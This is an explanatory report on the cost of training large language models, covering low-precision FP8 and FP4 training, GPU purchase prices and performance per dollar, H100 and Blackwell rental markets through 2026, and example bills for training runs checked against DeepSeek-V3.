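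FP8 also looks good in larger runs. Tang and colleagues cite results from Ling-1T, a model with about a trillion parameters. Its developers ran most linear layers in FP8 and found that the loss differed from BF16 by at most 0.25% after 900 billion tokens. Tang and colleagues also cite an Nvidia study in which an 8-billion-parameter model matched BF16 over 15 trillion tokens. That study simulated the 8-bit format, so it tested learning but did not measure speed. DeepSeek-V3 completed training on 14.8 trillion tokens with FP8 in its linear layers.

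All of these recipes leave the attention core in higher precision. Moving it to FP8 would raise p, especially for long contexts, but Tang and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Softmax gives each token a set of weights that sum to one. Adding the same constant to all of that token's scores leaves the weights unchanged, so the gradients of the scores have to sum to zero. The backward pass ensures this by subtracting a correction, δ:

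dS_ij = P_ij × (dP_ij − δ_i), where δ_i = Σ_j P_ij × dP_ij.

Here S denotes the scores, P the weights, i the token that attends, j the tokens it attends to, and d a gradient. The weights P_ij sum to one over j, so the terms on the right sum to zero.

To save time, the usual software calculates the correction δ from the output stored during the forward pass. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same result as the slower calculation. In FP8, the stored output comes from rounded weights, while the backward pass uses unrounded weights and a separately rounded gradient, so δ is slightly off and the gradients don't sum to exactly zero. This small error keeps pushing some of the model's internal channels in the same direction. In a 1.67-billion-parameter model, one learned multiplier in the attention layers had grown to 5.4 by step 6,000, compared with 1.2 in a run with a corrected δ. Eventually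 a few channels dominate the attention scores, and attention can become concentrated on just a few tokens.

The researchers trained models of three sizes on 30 billion tokens each. The table gives the loss on text held out from training.

| Parameters | BF16 attention | FP8 attention, usual correction | FP8 attention, matched correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 billion | 1.523 | 1.540 | 1.523 |
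| 1.67 billion | 1.418 | 1.897 | 1.416 |
| 5.29 billion | 1.335 | 1.933 | 1.337 |

The loss was about 1% too high in the smallest model and 45% too high in the largest, so a developer who tested only the smallest might have accepted the error. Short tests can also mislead. When the 1.67-billion-parameter model was extended to longer contexts, the gap in loss took about 20 billion tokens to exceed 0.01. In one design that mixed attention with another kind of layer, the loss stayed almost normal even though the multipliers had clearly gone wrong.

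Their remedy, Delta-Matching, computes δ from the same rounded numbers that the backward pass uses. It restores the loss at all three sizes, but it is not yet clear whether it saves money. On an H100, the new attention code is faster than FlashAttention-3, a well-known BF16 implementation, but at one common setting it is slower than Nvidia's own BF16 version. The researchers did not time whole training runs.

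Failures that appear late in a run are expensive. If FP8 makes a run 1.25 times as fast, the run takes 80% of the BF16 time, but a developer who has to repeat a quarter of it loses the entire saving.

### Training in four bits

FP4 has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. If a group of numbers is scaled so that its largest becomes 6, any number less than 1/24 as large as that one rounds to zero. NVFP4 therefore uses groups of only 16 numbers and gives each group its own scaling factor in E4M3, plus one FP32 factor for the whole matrix. The factors bring storage to about 4.5 bits per number.

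Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* uses four techniques to make training work in FP4. One keeps the most sensitive layers in BF16. Another applies a random Hadamard transform to the inputs, in groups of 16, before the parameter gradients are computed. The transform takes sums and differences that spread one large value over the whole group, and applying it to both inputs of a matrix product cancels it out of the result. A third scales the parameters in 16 × 16 blocks so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded values.

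The fourth technique, stochastic rounding, applies to gradients. Ordinary rounding always turns 0.7 into 0.5, and errors in the same direction add up over many steps. Stochastic rounding turns 0.7 into 0.5 60% of the time and into 1 the other 40%, so the average stays at 0.7. When Nvidia removed any one of the four techniques from a 12-billion-parameter run, the loss got worse.

That model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 baseline for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 62.58%, against 62.62% for the baseline. On coding it scored 56.7% against 59.5%, a gap Nvidia suspects is noise. Because the baseline is FP8, the comparison leaves out any loss from going from 16 bits to 8. It also doesn't measure speed, because the work only simulated NVFP4. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a later Nvidia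 paper, says the numbers were rounded and then multiplied in BF16.

Nvidia trained the two larger Nemotron 3 models, Super and Ultra, with real FP4 arithmetic. Both are mixtures of experts that replace most attention layers with Mamba layers, which use less compute and carry a fixed-size summary of the text so far. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes stable training in NVFP4 for up to 25 trillion tokens. Ultra, the larger model, has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its training took 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as DeepSeek-V3's.

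A good deal of each model stays in higher precision:

| Part kept out of FP4 | Format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Last 15% of the network | BF16 | Training can diverge without it |
| Projections into and out of attention | BF16 | The model has few attention layers and depends on them |
| Mamba output projections | 8-bit (MXFP8) | In FP4, up to 40% of the values round to zero in the smallest model |
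| Projections that shrink the experts' input | BF16 | They take so little time that FP4 would hardly help |
| Layers that predict several tokens ahead | BF16 | They sit at the end of the network, and Nvidia wants to preserve this ability |
| Embeddings | BF16 | – |

To check how Ultra's training was going, Nvidia branched off short runs after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued them in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the loss in FP4 was on average less than 0.4% higher than in BF16. The branches started from parameters trained in FP4, so they may understate the gap to a model trained in BF16 from the beginning. Training later diverged, and switching to BF16 did not stop it. This suggests that FP4 arithmetic was not sustaining the divergence, but FP4 may still have done damage earlier in the run.

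Nvidia found one side effect of training in NVFP4. It trained two copies of Nano, the smallest Nemotron 3 model, for a trillion tokens each, one in BF16 and one in NVFP4. The NVFP4 copy had about three times as many parameter gradients equal to zero.

Researchers disagree about how much of a network has to stay in higher precision. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best features of several recipes and kept the last 15% of the network in BF16. After a trillion tokens, the loss was less than 1.2% higher than with BF16 training for an 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% higher for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. The 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer was in FP4. They found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes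 often looked better at first.

In *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model of that name in NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting the first or last layers. The model normalises its internal values at nearly every step, which may have helped it train without the exemption. Training ran about 20% faster than in BF16, although FP4's peak on Blackwell chips is four to six times that of BF16. Under the formula, a developer would get this speedup if FP4 reached its peak advantage but accelerated only about a fifth of the step. A larger model with wider matrices could gain more.

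### Whether a cheaper operation buys as much learning

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its parameters N and training tokens D. Agrusa and colleagues describe how an earlier method, Quartet, extended these laws to low precision. Rounding errors in the forward pass make the model perform as if it had fewer parameters, and bias in the backward pass makes it perform as if it had trained on fewer tokens. Training still takes 6ND operations, but each one lowers the loss by less.

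In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in BF16, NVFP4 and MXFP4. MXFP4 is another 4-bit format, in which each group of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor that must be a power of two. Compared with BF16, the loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as the NVFP4 model. The two formats have the same peak speed on the same chips, so each operation in MXFP4 produced about a quarter less learning.

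To compare bills for equally good models, the speed-up has to be divided by the extra training:

net speed-up = speed-up ÷ (1 + share of extra tokens).

In Nvidia's experiment, closing a gap of one percentage point took 36% more tokens. If the same ratio held elsewhere, closing a gap of 0.3% would take about 10% more tokens, and closing a gap of 0.6% would take about 20% more. A gap of 0.6% would therefore cancel Dory's 20% speed-up, and a gap like that of Nemotron 3 Ultra would cancel about half of it. For FP8, a gap of 0.25% would reduce the best speed-up in the timings above from 1.28 to about 1.18.

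This is a rough calculation from one model size and one run length, and it may be too pessimistic for large models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports a loss gap of under 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% for one with 8 billion. The second model's benchmark scores were comparable to those of the same model trained in BF16. However, loss usually falls more slowly late in a run, so closing the same gap would take relatively more tokens.

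Developers can also avoid much of the gap by finishing in BF16. Nvidia found that switching to BF16 near the end of training, while the learning rate falls, reduces the gap. If a lower-precision format is 1.2 times as fast as BF16 and handles the first 80% of the work, the whole run is 1.15 times as fast as one done entirely in BF16 and costs 13% less.

### How much to take off the bill

A reasonable estimate is that FP8 makes a run 5% to 25% cheaper than BF16 for the same number of tokens on the same chip. The lower end applies to models with long contexts or runs in which chips spend a lot of time waiting for one another. The upper end requires about 60% of the step to run 1.7 times as fast, which is a little more than the best case Wang and colleagues measured. Dory's speed-up with FP4 corresponds to a saving of 17%, which is in the same range, but a single 4-billion-parameter model is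 weak evidence of what FP4 can save in a frontier run. Any extra tokens needed to reach the same loss would reduce these savings.

FP8 also widens the H100's lead over the A100, which doesn't support it. The H100's useful speed in BF16 was 2.0 to 2.3 times the A100's, and a saving of 5% to 25% from FP8 raises that to between 2.1 and 3.1 times. That is well short of the fourfold gain on Nvidia's product page.

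## What a chip costs to buy and to rent

In 2023 an H100 cost about two and a half times as much as an A100, but its useful speed in BF16 was only 2.0 to 2.3 times as high, so the chip alone gave buyers slightly less BF16 training per dollar. The H100 is better value when the cost of the server is included, and later chips offered much more for the money. Rents have been harder to predict. The hourly price of an H100 fell until late 2025 and then rose, even though the chip was by then three years old.

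### What buyers paid

Most AI chips have no official list price. In the methodology for its dataset of chip sales, Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid from news reports, analysts' figures, executives' remarks and Nvidia's revenue. The best evidence on the H100 is a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had taken in $100 billion from 4 million H100s and H200s, not counting China. That is an average of $25,000 per chip, but both of his numbers look rounded, and Epoch AI's own revenue model suggests a price closer to $30,000.

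| Chip | Estimated price of the chip | Reported price of a full system, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | $25,000 (Nvidia's list price in 2020) |
| H100, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | about $34,000 |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | $36,000–49,000 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | $42,000–55,000 |

Nvidia mostly sells its GB200 and GB300 Blackwell systems as racks of 72 GPUs. A rack costs around $3 million to $4 million, including a lot of networking equipment.

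Large customers can pay much less than small ones. By 2025, analysts estimated that the biggest cloud companies paid about $23,700 per GPU for a complete H100 server, while publicly listed prices stayed near $35,000.

### How much computing a dollar bought

In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI combined such prices with estimates of how many chips of 24 kinds were sold. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025 it calculated

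performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold),

where the sums run over all the chips and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. The more buyers spend on a chip, the more that chip counts in the average.

The fitted growth rate of the computing that a dollar buys is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found a doubling time of about 2.5 years, or growth of 33% a year. That study counted each model once, regardless of sales, and measured speed in 32-bit arithmetic, so some of the difference may come from the method.

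Most of the recent growth came in the second half of the period. In the table, an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1, and the averages and shares are calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly figures.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

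Average performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to H100s. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $28,000 in 2024. After buyers moved to Blackwell, the average roughly doubled each year. Developers who kept buying H100s gained much less, since the H100's performance-per-dollar score rose only from 0.80 to 1.00 over the three years, through price cuts and inflation.

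The series also stops at the end of 2025, just before a memory shortage pushed up the price of servers.

### What the measure leaves out

"Performance" in these figures means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For the H100 that is 989 × 16 in BF16 or 1,979 × 8 in FP8, and both come to about 15,800. The measure therefore does not reflect the H100's ability to do twice as many operations per second in 8 bits as in 16.

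On this scale, an A100 scored 0.63 in early 2023 and an H100 scored 0.80, 27% more. If raw operations are counted instead, the H100 at its FP8 peak performs about 2.5 times as many per dollar as the A100 at its BF16 peak. Neither comparison includes the cost of the server or adjusts for the share of peak performance that real training runs achieve.

The next table compares the two chips in four ways, pricing the A100 at $12,000 and the H100 at $30,000. The last column adds $10,000 per chip for its share of a server. That is roughly the difference in cost between the chip and the full system in a 2023 estimate for the H100, and we assume it was the same for the A100.

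| H100 compared with A100 | Speed | Speed per dollar, chip only | Speed per dollar, with server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, both in BF16 | 3.2× | 1.27× | 1.7× |
| Peak, H100 in FP8 | 6.3× | 2.5× | 3.5× |
| Useful speed, both in BF16 | 2.0–2.3× | 0.8–0.9× | 1.1–1.3× |
| Useful speed, H100 partly in FP8 | 2.1–3.1× | 0.8–1.2× | 1.2–1.7× |

The 27% is the increase in peak speed per dollar in a format that both chips support. The 2.5 is an upper limit, reachable only by running every operation in FP8 without any loss, which no training run does. The bottom two rows are the relevant ones for the cost of training a model, and the server column is the more realistic. By those figures, the H100 was a modest improvement for its first buyers.

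All of these ratios depend on uncertain prices. The H100's 27% advantage becomes a 9% disadvantage if the A100's price is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and the H100's is at the top, and it grows to 76% if those positions are reversed. A January 2026 version of the Epoch AI dataset used $25,000 for the H100 in every year, which would make the advantage 52%.

Multiplying by bit width also affects the end of the series, where the GB300 scores about a third higher per dollar than the GB200, although their BF16 peaks are almost the same. The advantage appears to come from FP4, in which the GB300 is about 1.5 times as fast. Measured by BF16 speed, the GB300 would offer about 14% less per dollar than the GB200 because it costs more. That would lower the average for the last quarter of 2025 from 2.3 to about 1.9. For a developer who trains in BF16, a dollar spent on new chips in that quarter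 therefore bought about twice as much as in early 2023, compared with the 2.5-fold gain in the published series.

These details matter less over a longer period. Nvidia's flagship in 2016, the P100, cost $5,700 according to Epoch AI. A GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and has roughly 200 times the performance, which makes its performance per dollar 37 times as high. Over nine years, that is also a gain of about 49% a year.

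### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look so cheap

In late 2025 Google's TPU v6e scored 5.9 on the same scale and Amazon's Trainium2 scored 4.4, well above any Nvidia chip. Most of the gap probably comes from the prices used in the calculation. Nvidia sells to outside customers, so its prices include its profit. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and Epoch AI uses what they pay the partners that make them, about $4,000 per chip in both cases.

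Nvidia's gross margin is around 75%, so it sells a chip for about four times its production cost. If Google sold the TPU v6e at the same margin, its price would be about $16,000 and its score would fall to 1.5, below the GB200's 1.8.

Companies that own the chip designs still get the low cost. Google DeepMind, for example, trains on TPUs and doesn't pay Nvidia's margin. An outside developer who rents TPUs from Google's cloud pays Google a margin, which these data don't include. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to other companies, so market prices may become available.

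### What a rental contract buys

The hourly price has to cover the chip, the rest of the server, the network, storage, the building, electricity, staff and the hours when nobody is renting. If a cloud company pays $34,000 per GPU for an H100 server and rents it out 80% of the time for four years, the server alone costs $1.21 per GPU for each rented hour.

Rental prices depend heavily on how long the customer commits. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry and also helps arrange rentals, divides the market by contract length.

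Short-term rentals include on-demand capacity, which customers can start and stop at will, and spot capacity, which is usually cheaper but can be taken back by the provider at short notice. Providers change their posted on-demand prices only occasionally, so when demand rises, the chips sell out first and the price may not rise until much later.

Contracts of three months to three years account for most rentals by value. Providers negotiate these privately, and the customer typically pays about a quarter of the price in advance. Smaller AI developers mostly rent for one to three years. SemiAnalysis regards the one-year price as the most sensitive to shortages, because customers who can't get capacity elsewhere turn to one-year contracts.

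Four- and five-year deals mostly go to the large AI labs, which rent 50 megawatts or more of capacity at a time, enough for about 24,000 GB300 chips. A provider can use such a contract to borrow money for the hardware, and no longer has to worry about what rents will be in three years.

In return for this security, providers accept much lower prices. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares annual contract revenue per megawatt of data-centre capacity. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, was getting about $40 million on contracts of three to six months. Recent three-year contracts at a competitor, IREN, paid over $20 million, and five-year contracts paid between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. At 480 GB300s per megawatt, that is roughly $9.50 per chip per hour on the contracts of a few months, $4.80 on the three-year contracts and $2.30 to $4.50 on the five-year ones. The contracts cover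 different chips and start dates, so these hourly figures are only a rough guide. Even so, two developers could be paying very different amounts for the same chip in the same month.

### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

The longest price record is in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. One column gives the middle half of prices for one-year H100 contracts, from a survey of providers and customers. Another gives a composite index that combines this survey with cloud and marketplace prices, weighting the largest clouds most heavily.

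| Period | One-year contract, per GPU-hour | Composite index, per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Q4 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |

The midpoint of the one-year range fell from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose 38% to $2.35 by March 2026.

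Between January and March 2026, the composite index fell by two cents while the one-year price rose by about a third. On-demand H100s had meanwhile sold out, so a developer would have seen stable posted prices for chips that weren't available to rent.

SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index for the A100, but no contract survey supports it, so it may reflect such changes even less reliably. An H100 rents for $2.35 an hour and is 2 to 2.3 times as fast as an A100, so the A100 is cheaper for BF16 training only if it rents for less than about $1.02 to $1.18 an hour.

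The evidence for the rest of 2026 comes from other measures. Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, put the H100's rental price at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to a Korean news article by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for an index of completed rentals at neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised on-demand rates.

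Joining these series into one line would be a mistake because they measure different transactions. The index of completed rentals was 4.6% higher in mid-October than 30 days earlier, so it stood at about $2.62 in mid-September. That is 20% below Ornn's figure of $3.28 from nine days before, but at least some of the gap comes from the difference in what they measure. CF Benchmarks, which runs its own H100 index based on on-demand prices, notes that no single transparent reference price for renting this capacity is widely established.

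Within each measure, however, prices mostly rose. The one-year price rose from October 2025 to April 2026, Ornn's rate rose in August, and the index of completed rentals rose between mid-September and mid-October. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 rents also rose in the week to 28 November.

### Why old chips became more expensive

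Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rental prices to keep falling. Blackwell chips do more work per dollar, so customers would pay less for older chips as Blackwell became available. This expectation was reasonable as long as customers could get Blackwell chips.

SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal first to inference, running models for users rather than training them. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code work through many steps and produce far more text than a chatbot answering a question. Image and video generators were also growing quickly, and many companies had started running open-weight models on rented chips.

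Ornn's September prices fit this explanation. The H200 rented for $4.56, 39% more than the H100, although only its memory is better. Memory matters especially for inference, because a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory to produce each token and does only a little arithmetic with each parameter unless it serves many users at once. The B200 rented for $6.75, about 2.1 times as much as the H100, and its peak BF16 speed is 2.2 times as high, so the same amount of peak compute cost only slightly less on the B200.

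Supply was short as well. In early 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of server memory were on course to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the increase in memory prices, according to SemiAnalysis, and some cloud companies postponed or cancelled new clusters because the returns no longer looked good enough. Customers ordering Blackwell capacity had to wait until June or July, and other customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

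Shortages of this kind tend to make themselves worse. Labs that might have returned their H100s when a contract ended renewed it instead, sometimes at the price they had agreed two or three years before, so fewer chips came back onto the market. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked could not supply even 64 H100s or H200s. SemiAnalysis still saw a shortage in September, when Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that "GPU supply has gone to zero".

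### Signs of a surplus in late 2026

Two months later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of chips in recent weeks. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which rents out capacity in its AI data centres, cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and that Anthropic handed chips back. Parekh also expects new US limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres to free up more capacity. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported brokers' impression that some developers had committed to more servers than they needed.

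It is too early to tell how far this will go. The price cuts are for Blackwell chips, and SpaceX's new rate is close to the $10.85 that EconoTimes gave for the B300 in late November, so its old rate may have been too high. The B300's rate had fallen 5.7% that week, but the B200's had risen 4.7%. If Blackwell chips become plentiful, H100 rents should eventually fall too, since the shortage of newer chips was one of the main reasons for renting old ones.

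People also disagree about how long demand can support high rents. SemiAnalysis argued in the spring that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. If so, rents could rise a lot before customers cut back. But in November, Phillips (2026) pointed out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of AI output fell sharply during the year while GPU rents rose. People used more AI, but growth in spending on it slowed. Cloud companies can't keep raising rents if the companies renting their GPUs earn less for each token they sell.

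### How fast a chip loses value

Rents are also the main evidence in an accounting argument about how many years of use companies should expect from their chips. A company that buys chips spreads their cost over those years. If an H100 server costs $34,000 per GPU, a three-year life means an expense of about $11,300 per GPU each year, and a six-year life means about $5,700. The choice can determine whether the company reports a profit or a loss, even though it paid the same amount for the chips.

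In 2025 the short seller Michael Burry accused big technology companies of inflating their earnings by assuming that their chips would last too long. Financial analysts made similar complaints about cloud companies that assumed a life of six years. Huang has replied that Nvidia's chips are durable, productive assets with high rental demand, as 정 reported. All of them have a financial interest in the answer, and so to some extent does SemiAnalysis, which favors the longer lives.

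Rents up to October 2025 supported the critics of six-year depreciation. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract had been falling by about 21% a year. Had that continued, a chip would have earned two-thirds of its six-year rent in the first three years, while a six-year schedule would have charged only half its cost against that income. The accounts would have overstated profits in the early years and understated them later. Electricity and maintenance add to the distortion because they cost about as much in the last year as in the first, while the rent falls.

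In theory, prices for old chips should also fall steeply when new chips are plentiful. If a dollar spent on new chips buys 49% more computing each year, the same computing costs a third less a year later, and old chips should get cheaper at a similar rate.

Rents then recovered. In March 2026, an H100 bought in early 2023 could be rented out for 77% of its original one-year rate, a decline of about 8% a year. Some customers had signed renewals that run to 2028, when the oldest H100s will be more than five years old. These renewals are good evidence that the chips will still work and be in demand then, so an H100 still has value after three years.

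It is unclear what the chip will earn in its fifth and sixth years if the shortage ends. The contracts in *Adding It Up* suggest that providers were cautious. A company that expected to keep earning $40 million a year per megawatt would have little reason to accept less than half that for five years. Providers accept part of the discount in exchange for certainty and easier borrowing, and some of the deals may date from before rents rose. But the rest of the discount seems to reflect an expectation that today's short-term prices won't last.

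## The same training run priced on different chips

In September 2026, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $23 million on rented H100s and about $21 million on B200s, assuming both chips reached 40% of their peak speed. The B200, a Blackwell chip, does more than twice as much work per hour as the H100, but it rented for about twice as much.

### The bill chip by chip

At 40% of its dense BF16 peak, an A100 performs 4.5 × 10^17 useful FLOP in an hour, an H100 1.42 × 10^18 and a B200 3.17 × 10^18. These speeds determine the GPU-hours in the table below. Dividing the GPU-hours by 2,160, the number of hours in 90 days, gives the number of chips needed to finish the run in that time.

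The H100 and B200 rental prices are Ornn's rates for 7 September 2026, which 정 reported. The A100 price of $1 an hour is an assumption that makes the cost easy to scale. At $1.50 an hour, for example, the A100 run would cost 50% more. The FP8 rows have 5% to 25% fewer GPU-hours than the BF16 rows, which is a realistic saving from FP8.

| Run | Chip and format | Rent per hour | GPU-hours | Bill | Chips for 90 days |
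|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | A100, BF16 | $1.00 (assumed) | 22.3 million | $22 million | 10,300 |
| | H100, BF16 | $3.28 | 7.0 million | $23 million | 3,250 |
| | H100, FP8 | $3.28 | 5.3–6.7 million | $17–22 million | 2,440–3,090 |
| | B200, BF16 | $6.75 | 3.2 million | $21 million | 1,460 |
| 10^26 FLOP | A100, BF16 | $1.00 (assumed) | 223 million | $223 million | 103,000 |
| | H100, BF16 | $3.28 | 70 million | $230 million | 32,500 |
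| | H100, FP8 | $3.28 | 53–67 million | $173–219 million | 24,400–30,900 |
| | B200, BF16 | $6.75 | 32 million | $213 million | 14,600 |

Applying the same 40% utilization to the H100's FP8 peak would halve the BF16 cost to $11.5 million. This common shortcut is misleading because DeepSeek-V3, the best-documented FP8 run, reached only 17% of the FP8 peak.

The larger run costs exactly ten times as much only because the table holds utilisation constant. If utilisation fell to 35% in the larger cluster, 10^26 FLOP on H100s would take 80 million GPU-hours and cost $263 million. The table also leaves out time lost to failures and restarts. If only 90% of the time were productive, the smaller H100 run would need about 3,600 chips.

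A developer with fewer chips pays the same total rent but waits longer. On 2,048 H100s, the size of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3, 10^25 FLOP would take 143 days and 10^26 FLOP almost four years. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in DeepSeek's hardware paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, that the cluster's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but policy and regulatory constraints limited it to just over two thousand. With 16,384 H100s, the 10^26 FLOP run would take about six months.

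The A100 is also less suitable for developers with limited power. The 10,300 A100s would draw up to 4.1 megawatts, compared with 2.3 megawatts for the 3,250 H100s, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

### When the older chip is cheaper

The cost of one operation is

hourly price ÷ (3,600 × dense peak × utilisation).

The H100 is therefore cheaper than the A100 whenever

H100 price ÷ A100 price < (989 ÷ 312) × (H100 utilisation ÷ A100 utilisation).

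At equal utilisation, the H100 is cheaper per operation as long as its hourly price is less than 3.2 times the A100's. In measured useful speed, however, the H100 was only 2.0 to 2.3 times as fast, so that range is the more realistic limit on the price ratio.

The next table gives the rent at which a training run would cost the same on an A100 as on an H100. The first three H100 prices are midpoints of the one-year contract range in SemiAnalysis' survey, and the last is Ornn's rate.

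| Date | H100 rent | Matching A100 rent, equal utilisation | Matching A100 rent, measured speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | $0.96 | $1.33–1.53 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $0.54 | $0.74–0.85 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $0.74 | $1.02–1.18 |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | $1.03 | $1.43–1.64 |

At $1 an hour, an A100 would have been a poor choice for training in October 2025 but slightly better than an H100 by March 2026. A developer would still need two to three times as many A100s as H100s to finish on the same date.

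The same rule applies to newer chips. At Ornn's rates and with the BF16 peaks that Tang and colleagues list, the B200 was about 7% cheaper per operation than the H100 at equal utilisation. The B200 loses this advantage if it reaches less than 37% of its peak while the H100 reaches 40%.

The same training run could easily cost more on B200s than on H100s. Reflection AI's Beam sustained about 470 trillion useful FLOP/s per B300, a chip with nearly the same BF16 peak as the B200. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP on B200s would cost $40 million at Ornn's rate. The same amount of training on H100s would cost $27 million at the speed reached by the chips that trained DeepSeek-V3, which, like Beam, is a mixture-of-experts model.

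SemiAnalysis' composite indexes are far more favourable to the B200. Around April 2026 they put the B200 at $3.68 an hour and the H100 at $2.82, a ratio of only 1.3. At those prices the B200 run would cost $11.6 million and the H100 run $19.8 million. But probably few developers could have rented B200s at that price. In the same spring, SemiAnalysis described customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market. At that price the B200 run would cost $44 million.

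Renting a B200 at $14 makes no sense for cheap training, because with H100s at $2.35 its extra speed justifies a rent of at most $5.23. Customers who paid more probably needed capacity urgently or wanted the chip for inference. SemiAnalysis similarly finds that the newest systems are best for serving large mixture-of-experts models to users, while the H100 can still offer the best price-performance for training.

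The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but better memory. At Ornn's September rate of $4.56, the extra memory would have to raise utilisation from 40% to 56% to pay for itself in a training run.

### The same chip at different prices

At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 7.0 million H100-hours, so its cost is proportional to the hourly rent. The run costs about $12 million at $1.70 an hour and about $23 million at $3.28. These prices are eleven months apart, but the first is for a one-year contract and the second is an hourly cloud rate, so the near-doubling overstates how much rents rose.

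| Date | Measure | H100 rent | Bill for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | $11.9 million |
| October 2025 | On demand | $2.20–3.00 | $15.4–21.1 million |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | $16.5 million |
| Early August 2026 | Ornn | $2.69 | $18.9 million |
| 7 September 2026 | Ornn | $3.28 | $23.0 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 | $19.2 million |
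| Mid-October 2026 | Median advertised rate | $3.53 | $24.8 million |

On-demand prices in October 2025 give a rough idea of the overstatement. Their midpoint was $2.60, 53% above the one-year price. If Ornn's rate is comparable to an on-demand price, the rise over the eleven months was about 26%, and most of the gap between $12 million and $23 million comes from switching measures. However, one-year contracts themselves became 38% more expensive between October and March, so the cost of a fixed amount of training can rise without any change in the hardware. EconoTimes reported the two mid-October measures together, and the costs they imply for the same run in the same week differ by $5.5 million.

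Most large neoclouds prefer contracts of at least a year, according to SemiAnalysis. Renting 3,250 H100s for a year at $1.70 per chip-hour costs $48 million, and the usual 25% prepayment is about $12 million, roughly the price of the whole 90-day run. The run costs only $12 million if the developer has a good use for the chips in the other nine months.

### A check against DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the GPU time for each stage of training, so the method can be tested on a real model. The costs assume a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

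| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's pretraining took 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. At 40% of the H800's BF16 peak, that should have required 2.31 million GPU-hours and cost $4.6 million. DeepSeek used 15% more GPU-hours, a fairly small error for an estimate that needs only the model's size, the number of tokens and the type of chip.

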